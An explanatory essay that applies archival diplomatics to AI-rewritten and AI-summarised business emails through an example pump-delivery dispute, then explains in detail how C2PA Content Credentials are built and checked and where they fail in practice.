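| Who had the authority to perform the act? | The supplier, who gave a conditional estimate | Only the supplier could promise a date, and it did not |
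| In whose name? | The supplier's | Nobody's, though it looks like the supplier's promise |
| Who had the authority to issue the document? | The supplier | No person issued it; the mail program displayed it |
| In whose name? | The supplier's | Nobody's |
| Who had the authority to word it? | The employee, who accepted the tool's wording | No person |
| Who decided its form? | The employee, within the habits of email | The software company |
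| To whom did the act apply? | The customer | There was no act |
| For whom was the document? | The customer | The customer |

The summary has an addressee but no author, and no writer in Duranti's sense. Its originator is the customer, whose account generated it. If the customer's firm filed the summary, the firm would be its creator.

The customer is hard to treat as the summary's author, because authorship needs an act and nobody at the firm wanted to put in writing that the supplier had promised a date. Leaving a default setting on does not express that intention. The argument for the customer is that software, if it is only an instrument, must carry out somebody's will, and the mail account belongs to the customer's firm. The summary would then be a note from the firm to itself, which would place the mistake on the side where it happened. The supplier can't be the author by the Charles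 II route either, since the customer's software was not acting on the supplier's instructions.

*Synthetic documents in the archives of the future* (ELTE, Budapest, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A machine-generated legal opinion that cites non-existent sources at least has a "quasi-author", whereas some AI-generated documents circulate online with no connection to any human agency. The summary line falls between these two, because a reader can trace it to an account and an email but not to a person who meant it.

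The summary may not be a record. Duranti requires a record to have stable content and a fixed form, but a mail program that writes a new summary each time the customer opens the thread may change the wording. A screenshot preserves the wording but leaves out the data behind the display.

If someone does save the line, it may still count as authentic. Archivists, unlike diplomatists, treat a record as authentic in relation to its creator if the creator relied on it in ordinary business. Duranti notes that this holds even for a forgery. By that test, the line is authentic if the customer's firm filed it and booked the crew because of it.

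### InterPARES and the documentation of AI

Duranti directs InterPARES, an international research project on keeping digital records trustworthy. Its fifth phase, InterPARES Trust AI, runs from 2021 to 2026 and had 101 partner organisations in 42 countries by May 2025 (Duranti, 2025, *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*). Much of the work concerns AI as a tool for archivists, for example to recognise notaries' marks on old parchments. The conclusions about responsibility also apply to AI-written messages.

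The project's researchers concluded that, under existing legal frameworks, an AI system is not the author responsible for the actions in a record. It could become one only if legislation made it a juridical person, an entity such as a company that can hold rights and duties. Duranti mentions proposals to do this in the European Union and leaves open who would then be liable for what the system did. For the pumps, the blanks in the summary's column therefore remain, because the mail program can't fill them itself.

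Responsibility for preserving records can also be lost when several organisations are involved. One InterPARES team studied a "digital twin" at Carleton University in Ottawa, a virtual model of buildings that takes in data from their sensors. The team found many connected systems whose operators each had authority over only their own part. Nobody governed the whole, so it was unclear who had to preserve its records. A rewritten message passes through a similar chain, from the sender's tool to the mail provider to the reader's software.

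InterPARES's main recommendation is to document the process. It calls this documentation paradata, which covers the procedures and tools that people use to create and process information, and the people who use them. Metadata describes a record so that others can find, display and analyse it, whereas paradata describes how the record came about. Technical paradata includes the model and its version, training data, test results and logs. Organisational paradata includes policies, staff training and impact assessments. Feliciati and Duranti (2025), in *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives*, add that archivists should collect paradata for as long as they use a tool, because a description written at installation soon goes out of date.

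For the polished email, useful paradata would be the typed sentence, the instruction to polish it, the model version, the time, and the name of the employee who accepted the result. For the summary, it would be the email, the hidden instruction to summarise it, the model version, the time, and a note of who had switched the feature on. Duranti stresses that the relations between steps matter more than any single output. The pump example supports this, since a log with only the summary line could not show that the summary had omitted "most likely".

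Neither firm could supply the whole list. The software company holds the training data and test results, and few businesses will keep an impact assessment for each one-line email. The source text and its link to the rewritten text are much easier to keep and would settle most of the pump dispute. Content Credentials are one way to attach this kind of process record to a file.

### The call to action of February 2026

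Archivists have the same difficulty with material they receive from outside. In *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), a group of practitioners led by the Library of Congress called on libraries, archives and museums to act. One of the report's examples is a librarian who receives an author's chatbot transcripts and has to decide how to document where they came from.

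Murray and Sternfeld argue that archives have become good at recording provenance for the material they hold, but that platforms strip this information out or separate it from the content once the material is shared elsewhere. A stored hash also can't verify a derivative version. The pump summary is an extreme example, a derivative with none of the email's history attached. They also point out that an AI system often cannot produce exactly the same output twice, so anyone who wants to know later what a reader saw must save the text at the time.

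Murray and Sternfeld call on institutions to invest in research that keeps people involved in each workflow, collaborate on shared tools, press technology companies for open standards, and publish their results and lessons learned quickly. They neither promote nor oppose the use of AI, and they reject the idea that a single standard or institution could solve the problem. Like Duranti, they separate truth from authenticity, and they leave it to researchers and subject experts to judge whether a source is correct.

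This sets out an agenda for a profession but gives few working instructions, so the librarian with the chatbot transcripts must still improvise. More detailed guidance has begun with audio-visual material. *Preservation and Trust in Scholarly Communications, Part One*, from the US standards body NISO, reports that in early 2026 a federal working group started to draft tiered recommendations on its authenticity and provenance. The recommendations do not cover email.

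### Loose forms and small forgeries

Critics doubt that a method for royal charters can cope with modern paperwork, let alone AI. They object to the assumption, set out in the fifth article of Duranti's *Diplomatics*, that documents are similar enough for scholars to imagine one typical, ideal form. Charters came close to that form, but emails follow few rules. A polishing tool adds to the problem because it can give anyone, including a forger, a correct and formal style. The American archivist Francis Blouin argued that modern organisations had moved beyond documents that each recorded a single transaction, and that diplomatics needed a new conceptual framework. In *Manifesto for a Contemporary Diplomatics*, Delmas granted that medieval archives and current records appear to have nothing in common, but defended the method as a way to reduce the uncertainty that having so many sources creates.

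Duranti had conceded part of this in 1989, when she wrote that correct form gives no reasonable expectation that a computer record is genuine, and that only a study of how people and systems produced the record can provide one. The pump case supports her, since the form of the messages contributed almost nothing, while the questions about persons separated an email with an author from a summary without one. MacNeil (2004) reviewed diplomatics as a research method and stressed the value of combining several methods, which seems right for messages whose wording no longer points to a writer.

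Diplomatics also presumes orderly record-keeping, which few offices practise. In 1995 Duranti complained that computers had produced "the sloppiest records creation ever", and she wanted organisations to prescribe forms, procedures and responsibilities for each type of record. No supplier will send every delivery estimate through a chain of approvals. But reliability comes in degrees, so the standard can still help someone choose between two emails, even if nearly all business email falls short of it. The polished email has a date, a known sender and an employee who accepted the wording, so it ranks well above a line that nobody read before it reached the customer.

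Many forgeries pass part of the test for authenticity. Kastenhofer's *The logic of archival authenticity* compares real forgeries with the 2001 edition of ISO 15489, the international standard on records management, which requires an authentic record to be what it purports to be and to come from the person and time it indicates. Medieval clerics sometimes wrote down an old spoken grant and dated the document to the time of the grant, so the content was true and only the date was false. In the US National Archives, someone changed the year on a pardon by Abraham Lincoln from 1864 to 1865 but left the rest as Lincoln wrote it, so that the pardon appeared to be one of his last acts before his assassination. The pardon went on display, and nobody detected the change until 2011, when an archivist noticed that the 5 was darker than the other digits.

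Kastenhofer concludes that archivists should label records by how authentic they appear to be instead of sorting them into authentic and inauthentic. Her proposal suits AI rewriting, in which a very small change can matter a great deal. Her definition of forgery fits less well because it requires an intention to deceive, and nobody intended the pump summary to deceive. Duranti's broader concept of falsity covers statements that are untrue through negligence or honest mistake as well as through fraud, so a diplomatist can call the summary false without accusing anyone.

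Kastenhofer's most worrying case for AI is that of the con man John Drewe. Between 1986 and 1996, Drewe sold hundreds of forged paintings and slipped invented invoices and letters into the archives of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum to give the paintings a history. Archivists rarely have time to inspect every item, so the false papers gained credibility from the genuine ones around them. An AI summary that a customer's firm saves among its real emails would gain credibility in the same way, without anyone planning it.

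## How Content Credentials are made and checked

Murray and Sternfeld objected that platforms separate a file from its history once it leaves the archive. Content Credentials address this by attaching the history to the file in a manifest, a set of signed statements about where the file came from and what software did to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project, writes the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the specification for version 2.3, sets out the data model and the checks. Version 2.3 was the first to let software embed a manifest in plain text. Version 2.4 added methods for web pages and for files such as source code.

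A checker can confirm that the statements belong to the file, are correctly formatted and have not been tampered with. The standard deliberately leaves out any judgment of whether a file's history is good or bad.

### Assertions, claim and signature

Software builds a manifest in three parts. It first creates the assertions, each a labelled piece of data that records one detail about the file, such as the camera model or an edit. It then writes the claim, which lists the assertions with the hash of each one. Finally, it signs the claim with the signer's private key to produce the claim signature. A file can have several manifests, one for each stage of its history. The last one, called the active manifest, describes the file's current state.

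The claim has two lists of assertions, "created" and "gathered". The signer vouches for the created assertions but not for the gathered ones, which came from somewhere else. If the supplier's employee types a name into an author field, the name belongs in the gathered list, because the software can't check whether it is true.

A standard manifest must have exactly one hard binding, an assertion that ties the manifest to the file with a hash of the file's content. The manifest is usually stored inside the file, and a hash can't cover itself, so the software leaves the manifest's own bytes out of the calculation.

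The three parts together make tampering detectable. Suppose a forger changes "most likely" to "certainly" in the supplier's letter. The letter no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If the forger replaces that hash, the hard binding no longer matches its own hash in the claim. Updating the claim to match makes the signature invalid, and the forger can't make a new one without the signer's key.

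### Actions, source types and ingredients

The history consists mainly of actions. The first action in every standard manifest must be either "created", for a new file, or "opened", for an existing one. Other actions cover edits, translation, publication and so on. Version 2.3 recommends that each list of actions also declare whether it is complete, although a checker can only rely on the software's declaration.

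An action can have a source type, which shows what kind of process produced the content. The values come from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The value for the output of a generative model is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Another value, "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", covers existing material edited with such a model.

An ingredient is an earlier file that went into the present one. C2PA's implementation guidance gives three possible relations:

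- "parentOf" is for a file that someone opened, changed and saved as the new one. A letter is the parent of its translation.
- "componentOf" is for one of several parts, such as a clip in a film.
- "inputTo" is for material that someone gave to a generative model, such as a prompt.

If the ingredient has a manifest, the software checks it, records the result and normally copies the manifest into the new file, so that the file contains the whole chain. If the ingredient has no manifest, the checker reports its provenance as unknown, which does not count as a failure.

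The guidance advises software to make a manifest only at significant moments, such as when someone creates or exports a file, because each signature takes time and may need online services. If the supplier typed the pump sentence, polished it and exported it as a text file, the result would be a single manifest. In simplified form, with invented times, it might look like this:

```
letter.txt
"We can most likely deliver the 40 pumps by 12 May,
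 provided the seals arrive this week."

Manifest 1 (active)
  Created assertions
    Hard binding   SHA-256 hash of the letter
    Actions        created  source type: digitalCreation
                   edited   source type:
                            compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
  Gathered assertions
    Author field   the employee's name, as typed
  Claim            list of the assertions above, with their hashes
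                   software: the supplier's writing tool
  Signature        certificate of the writing tool's maker
  Time-stamp       4 May, 09:30 UTC
```

The supplier's original sentence appears nowhere. The manifest records that a model edited the text, but not that "probably" became "most likely" and "if" became "provided". To document the typed version, the tool would have to sign it before polishing it and then list it as the letter's parent. Even then, the manifest might hold only a hash of the typed sentence, so the supplier would still need to keep a copy.

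### From "well-formed" to "trusted"

A checker, which the specification calls a validator, does the following, though it may change the order:

1. Find the manifest. The checker looks inside the file first. If it finds nothing, it looks for a link to a manifest stored elsewhere, or for a neighbouring file with the extension .c2pa.
2. Read the claim, and confirm that every assertion on its list is present and that the manifest has no undeclared ones.
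3. Recompute the hash of each assertion and compare it with the one in the claim.
4. Follow the signer's certificate upward until it reaches an authority on a trust list.
5. Check the signature against the claim.
6. Check that the certificate was in date, and that its issuer had not revoked it, when the signer used it.
7. Recompute the hash of the file and compare it with the hard binding.
8. Check the manifests of any ingredients.

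Step 6 depends on knowing when the signer signed. The software can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. A court could then check the pump letter years later, whereas a manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. A time-stamp proves only that the signature existed by that moment, so someone could sign and time-stamp an old draft today but couldn't backdate a new letter. Software without a connection can record the time from its own clock, but checkers don't use that time to judge the certificate.

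The trust list in step 4 is C2PA's list of authorities that issue certificates to the makers of hardware and software. A separate list covers time-stamping authorities. Users can add other authorities to a checker, and a checker may let them keep a private "address book" of certificates they trust. The address book may be the most useful option for two firms that trade regularly, because the customer could add the supplier's own certificate after confirming it by phone.

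The results fall into three levels, each of which includes the one above it:

| Result | What the checker has established |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest has the right structure, and its assertions and ingredients meet the rules |
| Valid | The signature matches, and the certificate was in date and not revoked |
| Trusted | The certificate also leads to an authority on a trust list |

The file itself is valid if its content matches the hard binding and its active manifest is valid or trusted. A failed check produces a specific code, such as "assertion.dataHash.mismatch" when the letter and its hash differ, rather than a fourth level called "invalid". A mismatch means that either someone altered the letter or the checker found a manifest that belongs to another file. Software that shows the contents of a failed manifest must warn the user and must not attribute the contents to the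 signer.

The specification is inconsistent about how to treat a manifest with a correct signature from an unlisted signer. Under its definitions the manifest is valid but not trusted, yet its step-by-step instructions require the checker to reject the claim as "untrusted". Two programs that follow the specification might therefore describe the same letter differently.

C2PA's specifications do not define how products implement them (C2PA, 2025). C2PA runs a conformance programme for products, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes as a way to make tools behave consistently. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) advises against relying on the standard for legal evidence yet.

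### Taking statements out and adding them later

Nobody can alter an assertion once it is part of a signed claim, but a later claim can redact it. If the supplier wants to publish the letter without the employee's name, its software makes a new manifest that lists the old one as an ingredient, deletes the author assertion from the old manifest and records the deletion in the new claim. The record includes the deleted assertion's label, so readers can see what kind of information was removed.

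The old signature is still valid because it covers only the claim, which contains hashes of the assertions, not the assertions themselves. The old manifest as a whole now has a different hash, so the new manifest also stores a hash of the old signature, which has not changed.

Software is not allowed to redact actions or the hard binding, so a supplier could not redact the entry for the AI edit. It could redact other things, including an assertion that points to an ingredient, and the ingredient's manifest is then removed too if nothing else refers to it. If the typed sentence had been a signed ingredient, the supplier could in principle remove its history this way, though readers would see that an ingredient was missing. A supplier could also delete the whole manifest store. The guidance discourages this, but nothing in the file can prevent it.

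When the content stays the same and only the statements change, as with the employee's name, the software makes an update manifest. This has no hard binding of its own and relies on the one in the previous manifest, which it must list as its only parent. The only actions it may record are opening the file, editing its metadata, publishing it and redacting something. It can also add a time-stamp later, for example if the supplier signed the letter on a laptop with no connection.

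### Hiding a manifest in text

Photo, PDF and Word files can hold extra data that viewers don't display, so a supplier who sends the letter as a PDF or Word file can include the manifest without special techniques. Plain text contains only its characters. C2PA offers three ways to embed a manifest, or a link to one, in plain text. A fourth option is to store the manifest separately.

When text has no other place for the manifest, software can store it in invisible characters. The Unicode standard, which assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors. These are invisible and normally follow a character to choose between two ways of drawing it. A byte has 256 possible values, so one selector can represent each byte of the manifest. Encypher, the company that maintains the reference code for the text methods, describes the layout as a wrapper at the end of the text. The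 wrapper begins with an invisible space, followed by a fixed code that starts with the letter C, which is byte 67 and becomes the selector U+E0133.

The method makes text much longer. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters to the supplier's polished sentence, which has 87. According to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a program library, the specification recommends this method only where no other is feasible. Its advantage is that the manifest survives when someone copies text between programs without a file, such as by pasting a paragraph from an email into a chat.

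To check such a text, the software removes the wrapper, normalises what is left and computes the hash. Normalising is necessary because Unicode can store "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and pasting may switch between them. It doesn't undo other changes, so the hash won't match if a program adds line breaks, replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones, or puts ">" at the start of each line when forwarding the letter.

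Comment blocks suit source code, configuration files and Markdown, a simple format for documents. Programs skip comments when they run or display a file, so the manifest can sit there in view of anyone who opens it. WritersLogic's *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1* shows the fixed markers that surround it:

```
-----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- (address or data) -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
```

The markers enclose either the address of a manifest stored elsewhere or the manifest itself in encoded form. Markdown files can also hold the address or manifest in the front matter, a block at the top for details such as the title. The hash covers the file's bytes without normalisation, so even changing Windows line endings to Unix ones causes a mismatch.

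On a web page, the manifest goes in the head, the part of the page that holds technical information. Software can put the whole manifest there or add a link to one, and the specification prefers the link. According to WritersLogic's *c2pa-html 0.1.0*, the hash leaves out the element that contains an embedded manifest. If the manifest is linked, the hash covers the entire page, including the link, so nobody can substitute a different address without breaking the hash. Web publishing software can also break the hash, because it often rewrites the code of a page without changing a word, for example by changing the style of its quotation marks. A publisher therefore has to sign the page after the last program has finished with it.

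The methods react differently to ordinary handling:

| What someone does | Invisible characters | Comment block or front matter | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all the text | Passes, unless a program strips the characters | Passes if every byte stays the same | Copying from a browser leaves the manifest behind |
| Copies one sentence from the middle | Manifest lost | Manifest lost | Manifest lost |
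| Reformats it | Usually fails | Fails | Fails |
| Changes one word | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The checker warns the reader when a check fails, but not when the manifest is lost, because the text then looks like any other unsigned text. A forger who wants to change the pump letter would therefore do better to retype it, which loses the manifest, than to edit it.

An error also occurs if the customer pastes two signed letters into one document, because the document then contains two invisible wrappers and the specification allows only one. A page with two manifests fails for the same reason.

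### Finding a lost manifest

C2PA lets readers recover a lost manifest from a copy in a manifest repository, a searchable online store. A reader who has only the file searches with the content's soft binding, which can be one of two kinds. One is an invisible watermark that contains an identifier for the manifest. The other is a fingerprint, a value computed from the content that stays the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes a picture or converts it to another format. The standard does not allow either to serve as the hard binding.

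Someone could copy a watermark from one file into another, so the guidance suggests also storing a fingerprint in the manifest and comparing it with the file. Fingerprints match approximately, so the guidance recommends that a person look at the result.

The guidance also describes how a soft binding can expose a false history. In its example, a citizen journalist films civil unrest and signs the video. Years later, someone replaces the manifest with a new one and passes the video off as recent. A news producer uses the video's fingerprint to search a repository, finds the original manifest with its earlier time-stamp, and decides not to trust the new one. A supplier could use the same method to show that its letter came before a copy signed by someone else.

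Approximate matching is a problem for text because small differences can matter a great deal. WritersLogic lists a companion library that computes text fingerprints. A fingerprint loose enough to match the pump letter after reformatting may also match it after someone has changed "can" to "will". The search would then return the supplier's genuine manifest for a sentence the supplier never wrote. A recovered manifest helps most when the repository or one of the parties also has the letter itself, because the hard binding can then show which version was signed.

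### The summary's manifest

Suppose the customer's mail program also made Content Credentials. It saves its summary as a text file, lists the letter as input to the model and signs the result:

```
summary.txt
"Supplier will deliver 40 pumps by 12 May."

Manifest 1         copied from letter.txt

Manifest 2 (active)
  Created assertions
    Hard binding   SHA-256 hash of the summary
    Actions        created  source type: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
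    Ingredient     letter.txt, relation: inputTo
                   hash of manifest 1 and of its signature
                   result of check: valid, trusted
  Claim            list of the assertions above, with their hashes
                   software: the customer's mail program
  Signature        certificate of the mail program's maker
  Time-stamp       4 May, 10:05 UTC
```

This is far better documentation than the customer had in the original dispute, because it shows when the summary existed and which letter is named as its source. The program could also list its hidden instruction to summarise as a second input, which would supply part of the paradata that InterPARES recommends.

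If every check passes, someone who has both files can draw these conclusions:

| Question | Letter | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the words since the signature? | No | No |
| Whose software signed it? | The maker of the writing tool | The maker of the mail program |
| By when did it exist? | 4 May, 09:30 | 4 May, 10:05 |
| Did AI take part? | Yes, it edited the text | Yes, it produced the text |
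| Which earlier file did it use? | None listed | The letter |
| Did the rewriting keep the meaning? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did a named person approve it? | Unknown | Unknown |

The information about AI use and earlier files comes from the software that signed the manifest. A trusted signature makes it reasonable to believe that information, but a faulty or dishonest program could sign a false list. Someone who has only the summary knows a little less, because a checker compares only the active manifest with its content. The checker can confirm that the letter's manifest is genuine, but it relies on the result recorded by the mail program to show whether that manifest matched the letter's words.

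The summary passes every check even though it dropped "most likely" and the condition about the seals. C2PA calls a change that alters the meaning or intent of content an "editorial transformation", but no step in the check tests for one. If a colleague corrected the saved summary to "Supplier will probably deliver", the correction would break the hard binding and the summary would fail. Some cryptographers have worked on proofs that a change was of a permitted kind, which would narrow this gap.

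### Naming people and organisations

The checks also do not show whether anyone approved the text, because the core standard identifies software rather than people. In version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA removed the fields that named people and introduced the trust list for hardware and software. The letter's manifest includes the employee's name only as an unverified entry in the gathered list. In Duranti's terms, the signature identifies neither the author of the letter nor its writer.

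A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), provides an add-on for identity. C2PA (2024) listed identity among the extensions outside its core specification, and the Content Authenticity Initiative reports that CAWG has since released version 1.2 of its own specification. An identity assertion is an ordinary assertion that contains a second signature. That signature covers the manifest's hard binding and any other assertions the named party vouches for, so nobody can move it to a different letter. The identity assertion can also state the party's role, such as creator, editor or translator.

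An organisation can sign an identity assertion with its own certificate. Individuals rarely have one, so a service can check evidence about them, such as an identity document or control of a social media account, and sign a statement of what it found. The checker then has to decide whether to trust that certificate or service, separately from whether to trust the software. A checker that doesn't support identity assertions can still confirm that nobody has altered the assertion, but can't verify the name.

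With identity assertions, the pump letter could name the supplier's firm as its publisher and the employee as its editor. That would be good evidence of who endorsed the polished sentence, particularly if the employee had to confirm each signature. The evidence would be weaker if the firm's server signed every outgoing letter, because the employee might not have read this one. Similarly, if the customer's firm signed every summary automatically, the pump summary would bear the firm's verified name although nobody there had compared it with the letter.

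## Where Content Credentials fail in practice

A manifest helps a reader only if someone signs the file, every program that handles the file keeps the manifest, and the reader's program displays it. As of late 2026, many companies sign pictures, but programs are much less reliable at keeping and displaying the manifests.

Cameras were among the first products to sign images. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do so, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google's Pixel phones sign through their camera app, and Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) describes a signing service for photographers that covers still images but not video. Adobe's creative programs and the image generators of OpenAI and Google also attach credentials. A Japanese broadcaster said at a Tokyo summit in October that it had used C2PA in production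 for a year (IPTC, 2026). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026). LinkedIn shows an icon on signed images that opens a summary of their history, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026* (2026).

The British government announced on 6 October 2026 that it would attach credentials to some of its digital content in a trial lasting a few weeks, so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers could confirm where the content came from. Government Communications, the civil service body that runs the trial, suggests that readers use a free tool such as Adobe's Inspect website. A reader has to suspect a file, save it with its manifest intact and take it to a third-party site.

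### What platforms show

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran the first large test of whether platforms label AI-made content in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools.

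| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Meta's images |
| Pinterest | 67% | Google's images |
| YouTube | about 50% | Meta's images, among others |
| TikTok | about a third | Meta's images, among others |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Apparently anything marked only in a C2PA manifest |

IPTC (2026) attributes missing labels to mismatches between how generators record an image's AI origin and what platforms read. OpenAI and Google record it in a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the standard. Meta uses an ordinary photo metadata field. Instagram seems to read only that field and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest reads both but can't interpret Google's more complex manifests. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, which suggests that most of these gaps are fixable. The audits counted only labels,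 so they don't show whether platforms that ignore a manifest also delete it, which would remove the record for anyone who downloads the file later.

### Manifests that never arrive

Pictures on news sites almost always lack Content Credentials. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly crawl, analysed 7,350 pictures from 477 publishers in 122 countries on 1 November. About 40 of them (0.54%) had a C2PA manifest. In July, the crawl found manifests in 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22%), so the share has more than doubled.

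In the July results, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists OpenAI as the signer of six pictures, IPTC itself of four, Adobe of three and the design company Canva of two. No newspaper or broadcaster had signed any. Thirteen of the fifteen passed the check. One failed because its certificate had expired, and another because the file had changed after signing, which IPTC usually attributes to the networks that deliver and recompress web pictures. Fifteen pictures are too few to give a failure rate, but both failures can be explained without forgery, so a reader who sees a mismatch warning would be wrong to assume fraud.

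IPTC can't easily tell whether a publisher never had a manifest or a delivery network stripped it out. Most news pictures also lack older kinds of photo metadata. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares its crawl with a 2018 study by the company IMATAG. The share of news pictures with no embedded data at all was 80% in the 2018 study and 89.3% in September 2026, though the two samples differ. Publishers can do better, as USA Today did when it went from credits on none of its pictures in IMATAG's 2019 update to credits on 95% of its lead photographs in 2026.

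Ordinary users lose the data too. A screenshot doesn't carry over the original file's manifest, and re-saving or uploading a file often removes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". If the pump customer sends the installation crew a screenshot of the supplier's signed letter, it gives the crew no more proof than a typed fake would.

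### Checkers that pass the wrong file

Even when a file arrives with its manifest, the software that checks it may be faulty. Drupal, a free program for running websites, has an add-on module that reads the credentials of uploaded images, video and audio. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) reports that the 24 October version of the module requires a new checking library. The old library had four flaws, each of which could cause a file to be wrongly labelled "valid" or "trusted".

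The update also fixed a problem with large pictures. Drupal sometimes shrank them during upload, which destroyed the manifest before the module could read it. The module now checks a temporary copy of the original, but the smaller picture on the site still has no manifest.

The damage was probably small. The maintainer still advises against using this test software on live sites, and the module only suggests an AI label, which an editor can accept or dismiss. But a wrong pass is worse than a wrong failure, because a failure prompts someone to look again.

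Old files are also a problem, particularly for archives. At IPTC's April 2026 summit in Toronto, Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, pointed out that tools built on early versions of the standard no longer work with recent checkers, according to IPTC. A letter signed in 2024 might therefore fail a check in 2030 even if nobody had altered it. Detectors for AI companies' own output have also performed poorly. In August 2026, Indicator found such detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them.

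### Devices that vouch for false pictures

Even a checker that works correctly has to rely on the signer. In 2025, Nikon's Z6 III camera turned out to have a flaw that let users combine inauthentic images with authentic ones and get a valid signature for the result. Nikon revoked the certificates, according to Wikipedia's article on Content Credentials. SoftwareSeni reports that the signing service had still not returned in early 2026, so honest photographers could not sign their images either.

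Google's Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme currently defines. But Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, produced an AI-generated image whose credential identified it as an unedited photograph from that app, and YouTube displayed "captured with a camera" on a video that no camera had captured. The label later disappeared from the video's page. Buchanan argues that governments and well-funded companies could do the same, and they are the forgers a news agency has most reason to fear. He showed that credentials can be forged but did not measure how many false ones are in circulation.

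A camera can also sign a false picture while working as intended. If someone photographs a fake on a screen, the camera signs the photo because it did capture that image. Sony tries to detect this by testing whether the subject was three-dimensional.

Text has no equivalent test. Someone could read a chatbot's reply on one screen and type it into a writing tool on another, and the tool's manifest would accurately record that a person had typed the words. Anyone who took the manifest as proof that a person had composed the message would be mistaken.

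### "Signed" and "true"

The British government's announcement could lead readers to expect too much of Content Credentials. It says they can check that content comes from government and "has not been changed in a misleading way". A checker can detect a change since signing, but not whether the change is misleading or whether the original content was true. Golaszewski and colleagues warned in April that promotional material and C2PA's advocates sometimes overstate what the technology does. They point out that the standard is meant only to reveal tampering with the credentials and with certain parts of the file. Changes inside the "exclusion range", the part that the hash leaves out, can go undetected.

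IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers, which lets a checker confirm which organisation signed an item. IPTC's *Media Provenance* states that the list confirms a publisher's identity, not the truth of its content. Readers may not keep the two apart. Researchers from the universities of Bergen and Amsterdam surveyed more than 6,000 people in Britain, the United States and Norway, and Marianne Fjellhaug of Media Cluster Norway presented the results in Toronto. People who saw more provenance information generally trusted the publisher more, and the less trusted brands gained most.

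The study measured trust in publishers, not belief in particular stories, so it doesn't show that people take "signed" to mean "true". But the gain in trust doesn't depend on any check of accuracy, so it would help a propaganda outlet that filled in its credentials properly as much as a reliable newspaper with a poor reputation.

Labels also change how people judge unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews experiments in which only some items had a credibility warning. People found the remaining items more credible, even after the researchers had explained the labelling policy. Those warnings concerned disputed claims, so they are only loosely comparable to AI labels. Still, if Instagram labels 15 of 105 synthetic images, some viewers will probably conclude that the other 90 are photographs.

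The same review describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. An inbox where the mail program labels some lines as AI summaries is also a mix, so the pump customer might distrust an accurate summary and believe an unlabeled line that another program had rewritten. Gamage and colleagues found that a label's wording, position and design also change what people think it means, so two mail programs could give readers different impressions of the same fact.

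### The filmmaker's name

The human rights group WITNESS worries about credentials that reveal too much, rather than too little as in the failures described so far. Its report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, includes a hypothetical case of a documentary filmmaker, which Masnick (2026) quotes at length.

A filmmaker uses C2PA editing software because her foreign distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country during installation, and by default the software attaches them to every file she exports, through the CAWG identity add-on. The setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but the file contains her name, email address and country.

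C2PA's defenders can reasonably reply that the core standard has not named people since version 2.0, that identity assertions are optional, and that software can redact one before the file leaves the computer. But these protections depend on the filmmaker knowing that her name is there. The problem in the scenario is a bad default and a badly explained switch, and a software maker could correct both without changing the standard.

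WITNESS has two objections that better defaults would not answer. First, a government could require journalists to register their identity before their work can have verified credentials, and the standard would need no change to allow it. Second, a hostile state could identify someone by collecting locations, times and device details from months of published work, even if names are redacted and no single file contains anything sensitive. World Privacy Forum likewise notes that C2PA products automatically generate metadata that can include exact locations and details about creators. WITNESS adds that checking a file can leave a record of who checked it. The group supports AI transparency rules in general and argues for safeguards rather than abandoning provenance.

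The filmmaker's name stayed in the file because she sent it directly to people she trusted. A platform that strips metadata would have removed her name and protected her.

The danger is harder to see in text, where a manifest can be embedded in invisible characters meant to survive copying and pasting. If a writing tool added its user's verified name to the manifest by default, an employee who drafted an anonymous tip in it and pasted the text into an email could identify themselves with nothing visible to warn them.

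### Proving what is real

The failures above are most damaging when the aim is to catch fakes, since a forger can leave the credentials out. Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, instead signs its own material so that its audience can tell it apart from wartime fabrications. Suspilne describes a beta version that starts with photographs and will later cover audio and video. BBC Media Action paid for two cameras that sign photographs as they are taken, and the certificates cover both the software and Suspilne's identity as publisher. Readers click a "cr" mark beside a picture to see its history.

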